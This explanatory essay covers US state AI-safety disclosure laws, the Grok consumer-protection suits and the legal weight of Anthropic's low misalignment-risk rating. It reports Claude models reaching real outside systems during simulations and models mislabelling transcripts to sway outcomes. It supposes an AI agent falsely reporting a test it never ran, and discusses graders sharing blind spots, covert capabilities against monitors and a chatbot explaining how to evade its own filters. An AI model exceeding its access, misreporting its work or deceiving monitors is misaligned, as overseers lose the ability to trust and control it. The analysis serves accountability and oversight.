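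| | No material danger | Material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million, then $10 million for each later one |

A developer could also have avoided the $10,000 penalty for a first offence by correcting the problem within 30 days.

By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that included the good-faith exception, the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of independent audits.

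Comparing only the two maximum penalties overstates how much developers gained from this. The $10 million penalty applied only to repeated, knowing violations that endangered people, and the limit for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For an unknowing false statement that endangered nobody, the limit rose from $10,000 in the July draft to $1 million, although an honest developer that qualifies for the exception now pays nothing.

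The California exception covers a statement only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer therefore can't rely on it if its safety chief privately thinks a reassuring statement is false, even if there is plausible evidence for the statement, or if she sincerely believes the statement but has poor grounds for it. By contrast, after *SuperValu*, scienter under the False Claims Act depends on the defendant's own beliefs.

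Suppose a developer has an AI evaluator grade its new model's answers to 5,000 questions about making biological weapons. The evaluator marks every answer harmless, so the developer believes and reports that fewer than 1% would help someone build a weapon. The true figure is 6%, because the evaluator missed a type of answer that a biologist would recognise as dangerous.

If liability depended on belief alone, the developer would owe nothing. Under the exception, a court would ask whether relying on the evaluator was reasonable. A developer that had never compared the evaluator's grades with an expert's would have a weak case, especially when the subject was mass death. One that had asked biologists to regrade some of the answers would have a better case, but a small sample might not be enough. If 2% of the answers were dangerous, twice the rate the developer claimed, a random sample of 50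 would often contain none of them:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So a clean sample of 50 does little to support a claim of "fewer than 1%". With 300 answers, the calculation is more useful. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no dangerous answers would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A developer whose biologists had checked 300 random answers and found nothing wrong would have reasonable grounds for its statement. It would also be very unlikely to make this mistake, because a sample of that size would almost certainly include some of the 6%. No court has decided how much checking the exception requires. A developer that could not afford 300 expert reviews could make a weaker claim, such as that its biologists had found nothing dangerous in 50 answers.

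The standard of reasonableness will probably become stricter as companies learn more about AI evaluators' mistakes. A developer that has read about a failure, or seen it in its own tests, can't reasonably ignore it in its next report. Competitors' practices may matter too, although an entire industry can be careless.

The laws don't specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often put that burden on the party claiming an exception, which here would be the developer. A developer that let an agent run its evaluation and kept no record of the checks might struggle to show that it acted reasonably, even if it did.

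The exception covers only the ban on false statements. The same penalties apply to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that clause has no exception for good faith. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for cyberattack skills before every release, and an AI agent reports that it ran the test when it didn't. If the developer then states in good faith that it followed its framework, it might avoid a penalty for the false statement but still owe one for not following the framework.

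An attorney general could try a similar argument about the report itself. Large developers must summarise the results of their risk assessments, and a report of results that nobody obtained is arguably not a "compliant document". The developer would answer that legislators wrote a specific rule for false statements, with an exception that this argument would make pointless. This answer seems stronger if the tests took place and the report contains a wrong figure than if there were no tests to summarise.

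A developer may also discover an error after publishing a report. The exception concerns a statement that "was made in good faith", so a report that was honest when published probably remains protected. Repeating the claim in a new report, or in the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send the state, would be a new statement by a company that now knows the claim is wrong.

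### Illinois's auditors

Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks and safety reports. That section includes the bans on false statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's public claims were true as well as whether it published the required documents.

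Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor could still be lenient with a developer to win next year's contract, since the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors.

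The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and may be necessary for information about weapons. They could also make it much harder for the auditor to prove later what it checked, or to run its own software on the records.

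The report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
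- the lead auditor's signature, "certifying the results of the audit".

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

The signature makes the report an attestation, but the Senate's version sets no penalty for a false one. The bans on false statements and the fines apply to developers. California's July 2025 draft would have prohibited auditors from knowingly including a material misrepresentation, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but those provisions were removed along with the audits. In Illinois, anyone seeking to recover money from an auditor would have to sue for breach of contract, negligence or fraud, and members of the public would face the same difficulties as customers who try to sue a SOC 2 auditor.

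The Act doesn't mention auditors' use of AI either. An auditor would probably have to disclose an AI tool as part of its methods, but the list of people involved would not include it. An auditor might well use a leading model to read thousands of pages of test records, and the developer it is auditing may have made that model. Under the independence rule, buying a subscription is probably not a "financial interest" in the developer, even though the model might share the weaknesses the auditor is looking for.

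If an auditor's tool wrongly reports that a developer ran every test in its framework, and the lead auditor signs without checking, the developer can still owe a penalty for skipping a test. The developer could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on an outsider to learn what its own staff had done. An attorney general might also argue that no audit took place because nobody carried out the review, which would expose the developer to a penalty for failing to have one. The auditor would owe nothing under the Act in either case.

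### A bill that offered protection for publishing

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety protocol and transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

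OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Developers can also argue that they can't foresee everything strangers will do with a general-purpose model, and that one disaster could bankrupt a careful company. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought transparency rules should come with accountability. The strongest objection is that a negligent developer would keep its protection, so the victims of a disaster would bear the losses caused by its carelessness. By early December 2026, SB 3444 had not become law, but SB 315, which has no such protection, had.

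A false document would have mattered far more under SB 3444 than under SB 315. Under SB 315, an attorney general who finds a false safety claim can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Under SB 3444, people injured in a disaster could have argued that a developer failed the second condition by publishing a false protocol, and if they won that argument, the developer might have faced claims for billions of dollars. This would have given private claimants a strong reason to examine every sentence in the developer's reports, which they don't have under SB 315.

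The developer would have replied that the bill required it to publish a document and it had done so. This resembles the dispute over eClinicalWorks, whose customers used certified software, although the company had allegedly obtained the certificate by deception. A court would probably not have let a developer benefit from a deliberate lie. But it might well have protected a developer that honestly published an AI-drafted report containing an invented test, if the developer had not been reckless. The same developer could fail to qualify for the good-faith exception in SB 315 if its reliance on the AI was unreasonable.

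### Oregon and Virginia sue over Grok

Older consumer-protection laws apply to a much wider range of safety claims. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the two companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies assured users Grok was safe while it made sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. They were the first states to sue over this, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Baltimore had sued in March, objecting that the maker of Grok promoted the chatbot as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026).

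A non-profit group used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including more than 20,000 depicting children. The estimate did not account for whether the adults had consented. This was terrible, but it was not a catastrophic risk as defined in SB 53 or the laws modelled on it, so those laws would not apply to false statements about it.

*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) lists the statements that Oregon is challenging. They include X's declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, a clause in Grok's terms about limiting undesirable outputs, and a model card describing safeguards meant to refuse requests for child abuse material. Oregon also cites a January 14 post in which Elon Musk said he was unaware of any nude images of minors that Grok had produced, and added, "Literally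 zero."

These statements differ in how easily a state could prove them false. "Zero tolerance" describes a policy, which a company can have but enforce badly. The model card could be literally true if the safeguards existed but often failed, so Oregon may need to argue that it was misleading to describe them without mentioning the failures. Musk's post was about what he knew, which the number of images on X doesn't prove. Oregon would need evidence that he had seen the images or been told about them.

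Virginia's only claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed important facts about Grok. Its attorney general accuses them of "false reassurances" in his *Recent Press Releases* (2026). Investigators from his office found that Grok would tell users how to get around its restrictions by avoiding certain words. Oregon also argues that some design choices were unconscionable regardless of what the companies told anyone.

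The companies can contest all of this. In a post that did not directly address the lawsuits, X's safety team wrote that people had made the images by deliberately breaking the terms of service and working to defeat the safeguards. Some of the states' evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Citing the Washington Post, Oregon alleges that the whole safety organisation had only two or three people before Grok's image tool launched. Robinson notes that the newspaper was describing a narrower AI safety team, and that a handful of senior leaders handled other safety work.

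The penalties per violation are far lower than in the new AI laws. They apply only to wilful violations and are capped at $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. But the totals could be larger, because Oregon is asking the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable act separately. It would take 40 violations at Oregon's maximum, or 400 at Virginia's, to equal California's maximum for one. Both states also want the companies to give up money they made from the alleged violations, and Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers.

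If Oregon wins on the model card, other developers will have to take more care with theirs. SB 53 lets a model card serve as the official transparency report, so a developer that drafted its card with AI could face a consumer-protection suit in one state and a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk in another. The good-faith exception would apply only to the penalty.

### Whether these laws reward silence

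A developer that publishes nothing about its safety tests can't misstate their results. Laws against false statements may therefore discourage developers from publishing the details that outsiders need, such as error rates, failed tests and doubts about an AI evaluator. The companies behind Grok might have been harder to sue if they had never described their safeguards.

The new state laws partly address this objection by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information, but they must normally explain each redaction and keep the original for five years. In its July analysis, the California committee cited a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about lung cancer. A ban on false statements alone would not have addressed that concealment.

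Silence about safety is a safer choice for smaller frontier developers, which have to publish only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Consumer law limits this silence to some extent. Oregon and Virginia both accuse the Grok companies of hiding known problems as well as making false claims. But a state that relies on concealment usually has to show that the company knew about the problem, which is harder when the company never tested its model.

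SB 53 gives large developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because breaking a framework carries a penalty. The California committee noted that the law doesn't prescribe standards for a framework and only requires developers to explain what they do. If a developer promises that biologists will check 300 answers and they check only 250, it has broken its framework. If it had promised "appropriate expert review" instead, checking 250 would probably have complied.

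New York's law does slightly more to counter this. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, while California's law only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each risk. The good-faith exception may also help, because a developer that checks its figures carefully can publish them without fearing a penalty for an honest error.

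California dropped an audit requirement that would have addressed vague protocols more directly. Under the July draft, auditors would have had to identify any part of a developer's protocol that was too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied, and the attorney general would have received a summary of those criticisms. The Illinois Senate's version has auditors assess whether a developer substantially complied, but not whether its promises were clear enough to check.

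## A developer's claim that its own models pose low risk

If a developer promises that biologists will check 300 answers, an attorney general who has its records can count the checks. A developer's overall rating of its models' risk is much harder to test. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* on August 14, 2026 that rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low, as of July 15.

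Under Anthropic's definition, a model is misaligned in a given situation if a reasonable person who fully understood its computation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's guidelines for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. Anthropic's previous report, in February, rated the risk "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during what were meant to be simulations.

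### The argument for "low"

The rating mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, escaping onto outside computers or undermining a major government's decisions. It then considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these:

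risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic rates these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Its evidence includes tests in which the models were bad at planning or acting without leaving visible traces. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, had not turned out to be severely misaligned, and models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave did so conspicuously. Anthropic also relies on its alignment assessments, which test how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and on monitoring that would probably catch a model that repeatedly tried to cause harm.

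Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the checks on them without anyone noticing. If they had such capabilities, a clean record would prove little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a critique that Anthropic acknowledges this (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Holloway's safety case for an industrial control system rested on an unstated assumption that its list of hazards was complete. Anthropic makes the equivalent assumption openly, claiming that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz disagrees, because Anthropic prepared its defences for eight dangers and good results against those reveal little about a ninth. He also notes that Anthropic's claims together would imply a very low risk, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

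### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models, published an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but redacted nothing.

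The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

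A developer may not be able to keep citing limited capability as a reason its models pose low risk. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident.

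METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about models automating research. It accepted the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer.

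### Claude as reviewer and grader

The August report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a Claude model comments on an argument about the dangers of Claude models. Claude endorsed the argument but, according to Mowshowitz, also raised the concern that training could have influenced how the models performed on the alignment assessment. He thinks Anthropic dismissed this possibility too easily.

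Claude also graded records of its own behaviour. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company discovered the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January.

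Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The two stages found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. That is some evidence that the method works, but four successes are a small test. A method that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time:

0.47^4 ≈ 0.05

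All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, so they are weak evidence of how well Claude would spot a different kind of misconduct.

Claude may also contribute to safety evidence in less visible ways. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, points out that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). That figure does not show how much of the work was safety testing.

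### Why the errors are correlated

A second check adds most when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two graders each miss half of all incidents. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only a quarter, but if they miss the same incidents, the second grader adds nothing and they will still miss half.

Models with a common origin can share a blind spot. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research digest, describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other one. The experiment shows that a generally good checker can miss behaviour it inherited, but it used artificial quirks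 in small numbers of models, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Claude misses misconduct by Claude.

A similar problem could affect a grader that reads transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" by its models. A grader with the same tendency might accept the same excuse in a transcript. Graders might also mislead people on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models in high-stakes simulations and found cases in which the models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

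The developer's best defence of AI grading is that the alternative would often be no grading at all, since no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks. Human reviewers also have blind spots. The developer could reduce the overlap between the grader's blind spots and the model's by adding a grader from another developer, having people check a random sample, and planting known incidents to see how many the grader finds.

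### No incidents in 3,000 runs

Suppose a developer puts its model through 3,000 independent test runs and an AI grader reports no dangerous behaviour. The true rate of incidents may still be above zero. To find the 95% upper bound, the developer looks for the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

This assumes that the grader would have caught every incident. If it catches only half, the test detects incidents at a rate of p/2:

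(1 − p/2)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

| Share of incidents the grader catches | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.0% |

The catch rate is uncertain. If the grader found ten of the 20 incidents the developer planted, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, which would put the bound at about 0.33%. Its catch rate for real incidents could be even lower if it shares a blind spot with the tested model. If the 3,000 runs were 30 slight variations on each of 100 scenarios, they might provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, and the bound would then be about 3% even with a perfect grader.

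A low bound doesn't rule out harm at scale either. Three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 0.002%. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 94% chance of including none of the three.

The wording of a claim partly determines whether leaving out the grader's miss rate is misleading. "Our grader flagged nothing in 3,000 runs" is true regardless of the miss rate, although readers will probably assume that the grader detects most incidents. But a developer that knows its grader misses half of all incidents has no basis for the stronger claim "We are 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%."

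The omission also matters more if a decision depends on the figure. Suppose the developer's policy allows release only if the bound is below 0.15%. The model passes with a bound of 0.1% and fails with 0.2%, so the miss rate decides the outcome. If the limit were 1%, the model would pass either way. A developer that never measured the miss rate can still disclose that it assumed a perfect grader. Without that disclosure, the 0.1% looks like a measured limit when it depends on an untested assumption.

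### When an honest opinion misleads

A developer's claim that "risk is low" is an opinion, so it is harder to test than a claim that risk is "below 0.1%". The main US ruling on when an honest opinion can mislead is the Supreme Court's decision in a securities case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for its public share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

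The funds relied on a section of the Securities Act that can make a company liable for false statements of fact or misleading omissions in a registration statement, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can contain a false factual claim, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it uses a patented technology, when it does not use that technology.

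A sincere opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors expect a company to have some reasonable basis for its opinion. If the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume, it may be liable. The Court's examples included a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

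The Court said, however, that a company need not disclose every fact that undercuts its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved a practice. Judges must also read the opinion together with any caveats. A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear "the real tentativeness of its belief".

*Omnicare* interprets the Securities Act and does not govern the state laws on AI developers' statements, but a judge might find it useful because those laws also prohibit misleading statements. It could apply more directly to what Anthropic tells investors. Mowshowitz reported in October that the company had filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If that statement contained an opinion about the risk from Anthropic's models, investors could challenge the opinion under *Omnicare*, though the August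 report would still not be a securities filing.

### Testing Anthropic's claim

The rating itself would be very hard to prove false. A critic could argue that Anthropic's monitoring is much weaker than its argument requires, since the company found the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic could answer that a low risk is compatible with security failures, that it raised its rating because of the incidents, and that METR agreed with the new rating. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. If she is right, the vagueness of "low" protects the developer from liability and makes the statement less useful to everyone else.

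The facts behind such an opinion are easier to check. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a different model. The testers had worked on one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A claimant could prove an error like that from records, without showing what the actual risk was. Correcting it within days would help the developer show good faith.

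Developers can also be wrong about whether a safeguard is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer that certified during such a gap that its filters covered every conversation would have made a false statement, even if everyone involved believed it.

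The critic has a stronger case on reasonableness. METR doubted both the evidence and the methods, and part of the evidence came from AI systems that might share the weaknesses they were looking for. Anthropic's best answer is that it claimed only that the risk was low, not that it had ruled out misalignment. It also used several kinds of evidence, listed the main ways it could be wrong, published Claude's objections and let outsiders criticise the result. Under the good-faith exception, a court would ask whether the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which is probably a lower standard than METR's.

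The omission of examples from the public version is closest to the problem in *Omnicare*, because someone who read only that version might think better of the monitoring than METR did after reading the examples. Anthropic could reply that readers knew the report was redacted, and that METR had seen the withheld examples and still accepted the rating. This is a good defence of the rating but a weaker defence of the public version's account of the monitoring, because METR accepted the rating mainly for a reason other than the monitoring.

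The same distinction affects materiality. If the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, a flaw in the monitoring might not change the risk rating, and the developer could argue that omitting it was immaterial. A critic would answer that regulators and customers also use the report to decide how far to trust the company's safeguards, including with later models, so a fact can matter to them even if it would not have changed the "low" rating. A claimant would need evidence of this, such as proof that a regulator dropped a demand for further tests because it believed the monitoring was strong.

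### What a developer knows after a review

An outside review can weaken a developer's defence of its later statements, as the consultant's report did for MORSECORP. METR's review is less damaging than that report because the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But they also told the company that they considered its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic's next report repeated its account of the monitoring without new evidence or a reply to the criticism, the company would find it harder to argue that the account was reasonable. It could still disagree with METR if it had reasons.

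A favourable review helps a developer show that its opinion was reasonable, but only for the models and evidence that the reviewers considered. METR's agreement in October concerned models from July and was based mainly on those models' limited capabilities. Anthropic could not rely on it in the same way for a much more capable model.

Reviewers can also accept a conclusion while doubting a more specific claim. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. After reading that, Anthropic would find it hard to state without qualification that those models were below the threshold.

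A developer's own findings also limit what it can leave out of later claims. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cybersecurity incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. On August 31, Anthropic publicly identified two alignment issues in the incidents, so it could hardly repeat the earlier explanation now without mentioning them.

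Outsiders may learn much less from a review than the developer does. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described in general terms what was missing, so readers know they can't fully check its conclusions. If Anthropic quotes METR's conclusion in a later safety claim, a court could ask whether the redacted evidence, which Anthropic has read, supports the impression the quotation gives.
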